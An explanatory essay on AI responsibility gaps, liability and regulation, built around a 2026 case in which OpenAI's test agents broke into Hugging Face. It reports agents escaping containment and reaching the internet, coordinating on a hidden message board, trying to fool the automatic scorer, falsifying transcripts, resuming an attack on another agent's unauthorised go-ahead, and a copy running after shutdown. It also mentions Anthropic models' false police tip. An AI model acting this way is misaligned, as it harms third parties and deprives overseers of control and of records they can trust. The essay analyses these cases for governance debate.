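# Whether governance of powerful AI must wait until it is settled who is responsible

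## What responsibility and governance mean here, and the 2026 incident that tested them

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and supervisory bodies through which governments, and to some extent companies, control how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Powerful AI systems now cause large effects that no single person chose or foresaw. Philosophers and lawyers have not agreed on who is responsible for those effects, meaning who must explain, repair, pay for or take the blame for what an AI system does, and why. There is also no agreement on where one AI system ends and another begins. People dispute whether governments must wait for answers before they regulate, and since the summer of 2026 much of the dispute has been about one case.

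### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, with tools and little supervision. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models. It was measuring how well its newest models could hack. The agents had a set of practice targets in a closed environment, which did not include Hugging Face.

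The trouble had started two months earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its main public account, begins its timeline on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately and without internet access. On 26 May an agent reached the internet anyway. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security alert in July did not know about the message board or see what it meant.

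*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses the published documents to describe the weeks between. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, researchers linked it to the agents' message board, and OpenAI staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Another alarm on 5 July led to partial fixes. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board by the next day.

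METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) has the best figures for what followed. Two staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They counted roughly 1,200 agents communicating on the board between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. (Nguyen and colleagues list the 1,200 under 27 June, but METR's count is for the July board.) So far as the agents had an aim, it was to do well on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and they looked for information that would help them fool the automatic scorer. They had also misunderstood how the scorer worked, so the effort gained them nothing.

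The damage was modest for an intrusion of this reach. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI later added that its agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own research network. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions during the attack, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026).

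Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were involved. OpenAI's security staff linked it to their company's models on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that its models were behind it. According to Nguyen and colleagues' chronology, the company shut down the research models on 23 July and found a last copy still running on 29 July. OpenAI published a longer account on 26 August, the same day as METR's. It calls the incident a "warning shot", evidence that agents without proper safeguards can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

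The United Nations took up the case within weeks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose 40 members were appointed by the General Assembly, announced its findings on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*. It found that three conditions long discussed by researchers had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. It also found that OpenAI's case involved neglect of basic cybersecurity practices, and that the problem for governance is moving from AI models to AI agents. The panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, contains no recommendations and no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is.

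### Five things that "responsible" can mean

The advocacy group behind the first lawsuit over the breach argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Few people would reject that claim outright, partly because "responsible" can mean many things. In 1968, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility" (role, cause, capacity and liability). For the Hugging Face case, it helps to separate five.

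Causing the break-in is the easiest form of responsibility to establish, but it settles the least. The agents' actions plainly affected what happened, whether or not anyone is to blame. OpenAI's decision to run the tests with reduced safeguards also contributed, as did a supplier whose software had an unknown flaw and some Hugging Face users who had left credentials exposed on the public internet. The designers of the hacking test contributed by accidentally including impossible tasks, though hardly anyone would blame them for the break-in.

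A person who contributed to an outcome is usually to blame for it only if they intended it, or could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" at OpenAI. The security expert Marcus Hutchins says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence of hacking requires somebody to have hacked knowingly. These remarks concern only intent and knowledge, so OpenAI could still have been careless.

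A person can owe an explanation without being guilty of anything. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted far more detail from OpenAI so that others could learn from the case. Delangue asked for both an explanation and payment. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports these as separate demands, one for the complete record of what the agents did and one for $100 million worth of computing. OpenAI could have met either demand without the other, but at the time of that article it had agreed to neither.

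Whether the law would make OpenAI pay is a separate question from whether it should pay. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). In California, a provision in force since January 2026 prevents a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). The provision removes one excuse in disputes about payment but does not settle who is morally to blame.

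The duty to prevent the next incident can fall on people who had no part in the last one. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Hugging Face, the victim, improved its own detection. A rival developer that runs similar tests has the same duty, even though it is not to blame for the July incident.

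### Four gaps, and whether the incident shows them

A responsibility gap is a case where it seems someone should be responsible for a harm, but nobody meets the usual conditions of control and foresight. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the term covers at least four problems with different causes.

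Most people who worry about a gap mean a gap in culpability, which is blameworthiness that rests on intention, knowledge or control. A culpability gap opens when an AI system is so hard to predict and control that everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. OpenAI has a partial excuse, because the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about and no employee picked the target. This helps excuse the choice of Hugging Face, but it does much less to excuse the failure to stop the run. Staff had seen unauthorised internet access in late May, and two more alarms went off before the tests resumed in July. OpenAI later found that the monitoring system it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It was already using similar monitors on much of its other work, but not on these tests. Nguyen and colleagues write that these "were not unforeseeable 'escapes'",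 which seems right as far as the carelessness is concerned.

In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories allow anyone to assign and how much people strongly feel somebody should bear. If 700 human hackers had done this, each would be open to serious blame. An employee who misjudged an alert is open to much less, and the blame for all such employees combined may not match the hackers' total. So this case probably has a partial culpability gap, which might shrink further if the public knew who at OpenAI had decided what.

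Moral accountability is people's duty to explain their reasons and actions to one another, and a gap opens when they lose the ability to do so. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot tell a patient why an AI-assisted diagnosis came out as it did. The investigators of the July incident had more to go on than that doctor, because the agents had produced long written reasoning. There was so much of it that METR's team, working from about 1,300 transcripts, had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the team evaluated. The published explanations differ somewhat. OpenAI says a primary driver was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions, while METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees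 Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) warn against reading motives into such text at all, since in their view it reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the context. The incident did therefore leave an accountability gap, though it narrowed a good deal in the six weeks after Hugging Face's first notice.

Strictly speaking, public accountability is a duty of public bodies, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are thinking of government departments that use AI they cannot explain to citizens. OpenAI is a private company, so the incident falls outside their sense of the term. It still fits well enough the definition they borrow from the political scientist Mark Bovens, under which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. METR was not such a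 forum. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, excluded its safeguards and its own internal investigation from their remit, and could redact any non-public information from their report. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, and it praises the company's openness. It also candidly admits in a footnote that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting, which is a good reason for such investigations not to depend on a company's invitation.

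A thorough inquiry would need much more. METR's list, as summarised by The Decoder, includes running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. Bodies with legal powers became involved later. By early November, according to Nguyen and colleagues, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries. The gap was more institutional than technical, because OpenAI held most of the records and nobody outside the company had yet made it hand them over.

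Of the four, active responsibility has the clearest evidence of a gap. It is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say the gap appears when the people who design or run AI either are unaware of this duty or know of it but lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. OpenAI's list of reforms shows that clear rules had been weak or missing on when staff must escalate a concern, which team must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The late-May warning looks like a case of people being unaware of their duty, while the advice of 27 June to let the run continue could be either kind.

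Da Silva objects to putting all four problems under one name. He argues that their causes differ and that a remedy for one may not help with another. Complete transcripts, for instance, would give the public its explanation but would not compensate anyone. The objection is fair, and it bears on whether governance has to wait. A government could narrow the active gap by ordering each developer to name a person with the power to stop a run, without first settling who was culpable in July.

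### Many hands

Part of the difficulty in assigning blame has little to do with AI. In 1980 Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands: when many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it can be hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. Da Silva repeats the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, killing nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual who was enough at fault to warrant a serious penalty.

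OpenAI's situation in June and July resembled the ferry company's in some ways. One team saw the early signs, other staff judged that the run could go on, and the leaders who responded in July lacked the first team's information. Many hands do not always produce a responsibility gap, since one person may be clearly at fault. A gap can also arise without many hands, as in Da Silva's example of three-member committees whose majority votes on separate issues add up to a decision that every member opposed.

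None of the 700 agents carried out the whole attack alone, and they influenced each other. OpenAI describes one that stopped because the target was a real company outside its task, then resumed when another agent posted a go-ahead without the authority to give one. Other agents declined to take part. Although few people would want to divide moral blame among the agents, splitting the work this way also makes it harder to trace a particular harmful act to a particular human decision.

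### Rules before harm, liability after it

Governments can act on conduct of this kind before harm occurs, through advance rules such as testing, reporting or licensing duties, or afterwards, through liability, which is a legal duty to pay or make amends. On 26 May, as far as anyone has shown, no outsider had lost anything, so nobody had a claim against OpenAI. A rule requiring developers to report unauthorised internet access by their agents would already have applied that day. By 12 July Hugging Face had suffered a loss, and liability became possible. In practice, liability can also affect conduct before harm occurs, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to take care.

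Advance rules and liability also require different things to be settled. To write an advance rule, a legislator has to choose an addressee (the person or body that the rule binds) and say what the addressee must do. That choice is a decision about forward-looking responsibility, but it requires no verdict on anyone's past conduct. To impose liability, a court must find a harm, a causal link and someone to pay. In a negligence case, it must also find that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability does not require that finding, so the law can already make a careful company pay without blaming it.

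Tucker and colleagues quote the UN panel calling civil liability an established way to place costs on those responsible. The panel then lists the difficulties of applying it to advanced AI: proving causation, defining reasonable care, and dealing with losses too large for a single firm. Tucker and colleagues think the panel gave up on liability too easily in favour of technical remedies. They would start from who built and deployed the system and what incentives those parties had.

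### Who is responsible, and what counts as the system

Even if everyone agreed on who was to blame, regulators would still have to decide what a rule should cover. In July, "the system" could have meant the trained model, a single agent working on a single task, the 1,200 agents on the message board, which OpenAI calls a "complex and amorphous collective", or the whole arrangement, including the test, the shared software and the missing monitors. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and control software, so an inspector who tested the model alone would have reached a very different conclusion from one who tested the finished product. One panel member, Qinghua Lu, asks for assurance that covers "both the AI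 itself and the system around it".

This is a separate question from who is responsible, because either can be answered without the other. On 16 July Hugging Face could describe its attacker fairly well, as an autonomous agent framework that worked through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), but did not know who owned it (tracing agents to their owners is a separate problem). A week later the reverse was true. Everyone knew that the agents were OpenAI's, and because OpenAI ran the models, the test and the environment, it was the obvious company to question wherever one drew the boundary. If one firm had supplied the model, another the agent software and a third the computers, the two questions would have been much harder to separate.

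There are three main positions on whether governance must wait. The first is to settle responsibility before making rules, on the ground that the rules will otherwise bind the wrong people or excuse those who are responsible. The second is to rely on liability law now, since courts can already make companies pay for the harm they cause. The third is to govern conduct now and settle responsibility later, by setting rules in advance for companies that regulators can already identify.

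## The view that responsibility must be settled first

Some people who want to settle responsibility first think nobody should use a powerful AI system until it is clear who is responsible for what it does. Others think legislators should wait until that is clear before writing rules, while companies keep using the systems. These views lead to almost opposite policies. The two best-known philosophical arguments about responsibility gaps, by Matthias and Sparrow, concern the use of the technology, and neither gives a reason to delay rules.

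### Holding back the technology

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the premise that people can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between different actions. With an ordinary machine, the user learns from the operating manual what to expect, and so takes over control from the maker. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that.

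A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. The manufacturer may can prove that waiting times will approach the optimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted this particular wait. Systems that learn by trial and error have to make errors, so the failure need not be a design fault. Humans also cannot always supervise such systems. A program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas is useful because no specialist is there. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over some machine actions to be justly held responsible for them. Society must either stop using such machines, which he calls "not a realistic option", or face a responsibility gap.

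Matthias's conclusion covers only specific actions, such as that half-hour wait. In his footnotes he allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warnings, and that a society may knowingly accept a risky technology for its benefits. He also mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, although under strict liability someone can be legally responsible without being morally at fault. He does not recommend waiting, and in his last paragraph he asks for a remedy in "moral practice and legislation". Almost twenty years later he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

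Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues for refusing a technology, though only in war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks whom a court should try for the war crime. In his view, nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He adds that killing when nobody can be held responsible treats enemies "like vermin" and would make war crimes impossible to prosecute.

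Sparrow then rules out the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer is a better candidate, since an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts that the weapons of 2007 were similar enough to artillery for their commanders to be responsible in the same way. But the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices. He rules out the machine because he thinks punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer in a way that people find morally compelling.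 He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but cannot bear full responsibility themselves. He concludes that using the weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must answer for every act in a war, but think Sparrow overlooked an option. A person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever the machines do, which they call a "blank check". This removes much of the unfairness to the officer, because the person has volunteered. It is less clear that volunteering makes someone blameworthy for an atrocity they could not foresee. The arrangement would at least give relatives and prosecutors someone to question, and a government could require the appointment by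 law. Sparrow later based his case more directly on respect for enemy soldiers. A reply, *Robots and Respect* (2016), finds no real difference in this regard between autonomous weapons and accepted ones.

The argument does not carry over easily to civilian AI. Outside war, people often accept that an accident was nobody's fault and share the cost, as in Matthias's example of a remotely driven Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Someone who extended Sparrow's reasoning to AI agents would presumably say OpenAI should not have run its July tests unless a particular person could answer for whatever the agents did.

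Anyone who accepts Sparrow's conclusion needs strong governance soon. A ban has to define autonomy, bind particular armed forces or companies, and give inspectors a way to check compliance. The roboticist Noel Sharkey called for international discussion and legislation on robot weapons "before it is too late". San Francisco, Oakland and Seattle took a milder step with facial recognition, suspending its use until they could devise suitable regulations. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, accepts that narrow bans like these may be justified but sees several problems with broad ones. A ban on military AI might catch harmless logistics software, and a country that complied could lose out to one that cheated. A ban on self-driving cars would give up a chance to prevent some of the 36,000 road deaths in the United States each year. These objections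 to broad bans do not support leaving the technology ungoverned while philosophers work on responsibility.

### Holding back the rules

Supporters of this view give four reasons for delaying rules. A rule has to bind somebody, and with AI it is often unclear whom. Penalising people for what they could not control is unjust. Legislators who assign duties early may pick the wrong party and find the choice hard to undo. Courts can learn from real cases who should be held responsible.

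The UK government's AI white paper of March 2023 gives the clearest official version of this view. It says it is "too soon to make decisions about liability" because the issue is complex and changing fast, and it calls specific regulation of foundation models (general-purpose models that other companies adapt for their own products) "premature". After consulting on the white paper, the government still had no plans for liability reform. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, just under a third of respondents wanted the government to clarify liability, but it saw no "clear agreement" on where liability should sit. Among academics, Reed (2018), in *How should we regulate artificial intelligence?*, expected "masterly inactivity" to work better in the long run than a rush to regulate in ignorance.

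The white paper still set out principles for existing regulators to apply and raised the possibility of compulsory reporting for models above a certain size. Reed still wanted new regulation wherever AI clearly created risks that current law could not handle.

It is hard to find anyone in 2025 or 2026 who defends delay without qualification. Reed's own emphasis has changed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that current regulatory systems need modification to deal with autonomous AI. The nearest recent example of postponement comes from British finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the sector, had suggested that a firm could probably not excuse a failure by citing its AI's autonomy. By Reed and colleagues' account, the Mills Review, a 2026 FCA report on AI in retail finance, leaves the question of whether a firm can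 do so to future liability reform. But the review also recommends that the FCA develop AI tools to supervise firms, so it does not postpone supervision.

Writers who worry most about responsibility tend to want more law, sooner. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) calls clarifying responsibility "a central unresolved challenge" for deploying autonomous AI safely, and warns that the gap will widen unless designers build the foundations into AI agents from the start. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers agents that hire people online for physical tasks, perhaps without telling them they are taking part in a crime. Krook restates Matthias's choice between a ban and a responsibility gap, then proposes new criminal offences and strict liability. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, calls for general principles on criminal liability for agents' actions rather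 than separate amendments to dozens of statutes. It says the government should write the principles, and does not suggest that regulators wait in the meantime.

### Whether a rule can find its addressee

Some AI agents have no obvious person to hold responsible. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) examines how six open-source software projects treat contributions written by AI. Four of them make "the contributor" responsible but don't cover cases with no human contributor. The problem arose in practice when an autonomous agent submitted code to one of the projects, matplotlib. According to the paper, the EU AI Act has a similar weakness because its duties fall on providers and deployers, and an agent that acts as a deployer has no legal standing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) also describes agents that keep running after their owner has died and agents whose owner hides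 behind anonymous shell companies.

However, rule-makers can choose whom a rule addresses without first settling who is responsible. Matplotlib already prohibited such contributions, so its maintainers could reject the code whoever was behind the agent. Legislators can also create a new legal role for a rule to address. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for an "authorised self-driving entity" to answer for how an automated vehicle drives, and *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends something similar for robots. According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents establishes that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' behaviour, whether or not they follow its voluntary guidance. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, whose proposal appears in the overview *At the boundary*, wants a registration regime because the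 state currently has no visibility into frontier models and AI agents.

Cases where the AI's owner is dead or hidden are harder, but an account of responsibility would not help much with them. Even if philosophers agreed that the owner was to blame, the authorities would still have nobody to enforce rules against. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests sanctioning the AI itself. The difficulty hardly arises with frontier developers such as OpenAI, because the company that runs the tests can also stop them.

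### Control and fairness

Recent legal writing strongly supports the worry about control. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, point out that regulation usually assumes a company can foresee and control the risks of its activities. A bank that uses an AI agent sets the goal, but the agent chooses the means. The developer knows more about the model's weaknesses but does not know how the bank will use it. Firms in between adapt the model, often without fully knowing its weaknesses or how the bank will use it. If the bank bore every duty, it would have to answer for things it does not know about or control.

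This also weakens the standard remedy of requiring firms to identify risks, add safeguards, watch for failures and correct them. A firm cannot identify risks it cannot foresee, and it will struggle to correct a system that gives unreliable explanations of its own behaviour. Oversight may then become what Reed and colleagues call "a performative exercise", in which the firm meets the formal requirements but has very little control over the system.

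Firms may have a reason to monitor their AI systems less closely. Careful monitoring produces records that can prove a firm knew about a problem and should have stepped in, while a firm that barely monitors can plead ignorance. A single discovery can also count against a firm under several laws. If monitoring required by the FCA revealed bias in a bank's lending system, the bank could be in breach of financial rules, data protection law and the EU AI Act.

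This is a serious objection to badly designed rules, but a poor reason to wait. A firm that faces only lawsuits after harm benefits at least as much from ignorance, because missing records mainly make the case against it harder to prove. If the law requires monitoring, a company breaks it on the day it starts a test without monitors. Regulators can also go easier on firms that report their own problems, as the UK's data protection regulator says it does.

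The main reply to the worry about fairness is that a duty to take precautions must fall on someone, but assigning it does not require deciding who was to blame for past harm. OpenAI may not have controlled its agents' choice of target, but it could have run them with monitors like those it used elsewhere. Penalising a company for leaving out such a precaution is fair even if nobody could have foreseen the particular harm. Da Silva reports that the philosopher Stephanie Collins draws a similar distinction between responsibility gaps, which concern past blame or control, and duty gaps, which concern obligations to act in future. Collins thinks duty gaps arise from responsibility gaps but are easier to deal with, because filling one does not require finding an individual who was to blame for the harm or controlled it.

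The reply is weaker for rules that demand an outcome. If a rule says that a company's agents must never enter another firm's network, a careful company could still break it through bad luck. Regulators sometimes impose such rules and reject autonomy as an excuse. Reed and colleagues describe the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system, which marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator answered that whoever deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility. Reed and colleagues add that, in practice, regulators often soften outcome rules for firms that follow official guidance, which brings the rules closer to a duty to take precautions.

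### The risk of choosing the wrong party

The UK white paper warns that holding businesses liable for AI they use but did not develop could discourage adoption, while placing too much responsibility on developers of foundation models could hamper innovation. An early decision about who is responsible may also become hard to reverse once companies have built contracts and insurance around it.

But while a government waits for responsibility to be settled, the duties assigned by existing law stay in place, including the badly assigned ones. Existing law places most duties on the user, and Reed and colleagues think regulation that focuses solely on users is unlikely to work. Laws written for older services can also fail to cover the relevant party. When Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, investigated illegal AI-generated images on the social network X, it could examine how the platform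 dealt with the risk of users seeing them, but it had no power to investigate how the standalone Grok service created them.

Legislators can also spread duties along the supply chain. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but also give duties to suppliers, whose knowledge the user needs. British financial law has allowed this since 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier as critical, without finding that it has done anything wrong, if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then assess itself every year and take part in scenario tests.

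### Learning from court cases

Courts have an advantage over legislators because they see what happened and can fit a principle to the facts. Reed argued in 2018 that analysing a system after the event would be enough if the main goal was to compensate the victims of incorrect decisions.

AI agents make this kind of learning harder. Because an agent may behave differently next time, Reed and colleagues expect one breach to reveal little about its future behaviour. Judges also tend to assess whether someone took reasonable care by imagining themselves in that person's position, which they cannot do for an AI. As a workable standard for now, Reed and colleagues suggest requiring an AI to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. The Automated Vehicles Act already sets this kind of standard, using careful and competent human drivers as the benchmark.

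Court cases also provide little guidance without evidence. A rule requiring developers to keep logs and report incidents would give courts more evidence, so a legislator who values case law has a reason to adopt at least that rule early.

### What accountability can do before standards are settled

Someone who favours delay could still say that holding companies to account is pointless until there are agreed standards to hold them to. Lechterman partly agrees, arguing that accountability requires some basic agreement on who must answer to whom, for what, and by which standard. Accountability is mainly a way to check compliance with principles that people have already settled, and it cannot supply those principles. For example, an auditor can check whether a credit-scoring system follows a fairness rule, but the audit cannot settle whether the system may reproduce existing inequalities or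 ought to counteract them. Too many competing standards can even reduce accountability, because companies can choose whichever burdens them least.

A decision about conduct rather than blame must therefore come first, but Lechterman does not think the standards for conduct have to be complete. Records and impact assessments, in which a developer forecasts possible harms and says how it will reduce them, can reveal problems while people still disagree about the principles. There is also enough agreement on basic human rights to act against obvious violations.

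Lechterman also borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron between answering for a wrong and answering for a delegated task. An employee reports to an employer even when nothing has gone wrong. Developers could report to a regulator in much the same way, without being accused of anything.

Reports help only if the regulator knows which precautions work. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators know enough about AI agents to prescribe precautions, and suggest that much of the necessary expertise may exist only inside the major AI companies. This lack of knowledge is a better reason for caution about detailed rules than the dispute over blame, because regulators would still not know which safeguards keep an agent contained even if philosophers settled that dispute.

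## The view that liability law can answer now

Liability law can be applied even though regulators do not know which precautions work. Each company chooses how to contain its agents and pays if its precautions fail, so a court does not have to prescribe them. Some supporters of this approach think existing law already covers the companies behind AI systems and only needs to be used. Others accept that existing law has gaps but think legislators can fill them by deciding who pays, as they did long ago for defective products.

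### Companies and what their software does

Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused to honour. The airline argued that the bot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal sided with the passenger in 2024. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) discusses this case alongside a German ruling of June 2026 that Google is liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments because it regarded the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

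Schneier thinks the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. If an employee signs a contract in a company's name, the company has to honour it, and Schneier sees no reason for that to change when software does the employee's job. Otherwise companies could replace people with AI and escape responsibility for mistakes.

This works well for chatbots and search summaries, which companies put in front of the public to speak for them, but less clearly for the break-in at Hugging Face. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American definition of agency, under which the agent agrees to act on someone's behalf and subject to that person's control. It isn't obvious that software can agree to anything, and OpenAI had lost control of its agents. Kolt, a legal scholar, finds agency law useful for describing what can go wrong when people delegate tasks to AI, but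 doubts the usual remedies. Incentives, monitoring and penalties may not work on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human employee could match.

Tucker and colleagues (October 2026) don't need the analogy with employees, because they regard the break-in as the company's own misconduct. They say that the system did what its makers built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and leaves the rules weak. They complain that the UN panel shifted the blame from the company to the model with phrases such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory is software in OpenAI's test environment). They also argue that a government can act on corporate misconduct without defending a forecast on which experts disagree, as it would have to if it acted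 out of fear of losing control of AI.

They overstate the case a little, since OpenAI had also tried to isolate the agents, and an agent that escapes is not doing what its makers wanted. But this hardly matters for liability. If the shortcuts were a logical result of the test's design, OpenAI could have foreseen them, and foreseeability is one of the things someone suing for negligence has to show.

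### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made much the same argument in court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," Bonta told reporters (Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

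The complaint alleges many failures besides the one in July. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A loss of control could range from a brief internet connection to a break-in, so the number is better evidence of how often containment fails than of how much harm results. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation, saying it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

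The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Traditional examples of public nuisance include blocked roads and polluted rivers.

A court can decide both claims without asking whether an AI agent can be to blame for anything. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the court will look at what OpenAI did and what it told people. Bonta says that the company assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and that it did not follow its own policies. If the assurances were misleading, they were misleading before any agent attacked anyone. The nuisance claim concerns whether OpenAI's way of testing endangers the public. In the same way, a court can find that a leaking chemical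 tank is a danger and order the owner to fix it.

The state also did not have to work out which people at OpenAI were to blame before suing. It is suing the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed defendants. Plaintiffs in California routinely include unnamed defendants so that they can add people once they know who they are. This is a practical answer to the problem of many hands, at least for starting a case.

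Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement to every customer. The orders probably matter more than the money. An order telling OpenAI how to test its models would work much like an advance rule, except that a judge would write it and it would bind only OpenAI.

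OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide standards.

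The objection to being singled out has some merit. Days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents involving more than one company. It cites news reports that OpenAI's agents tried to breach the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government health database, and that Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall around vote counts in Georgia. A court order against OpenAI alone would not restrict Anthropic's tests.

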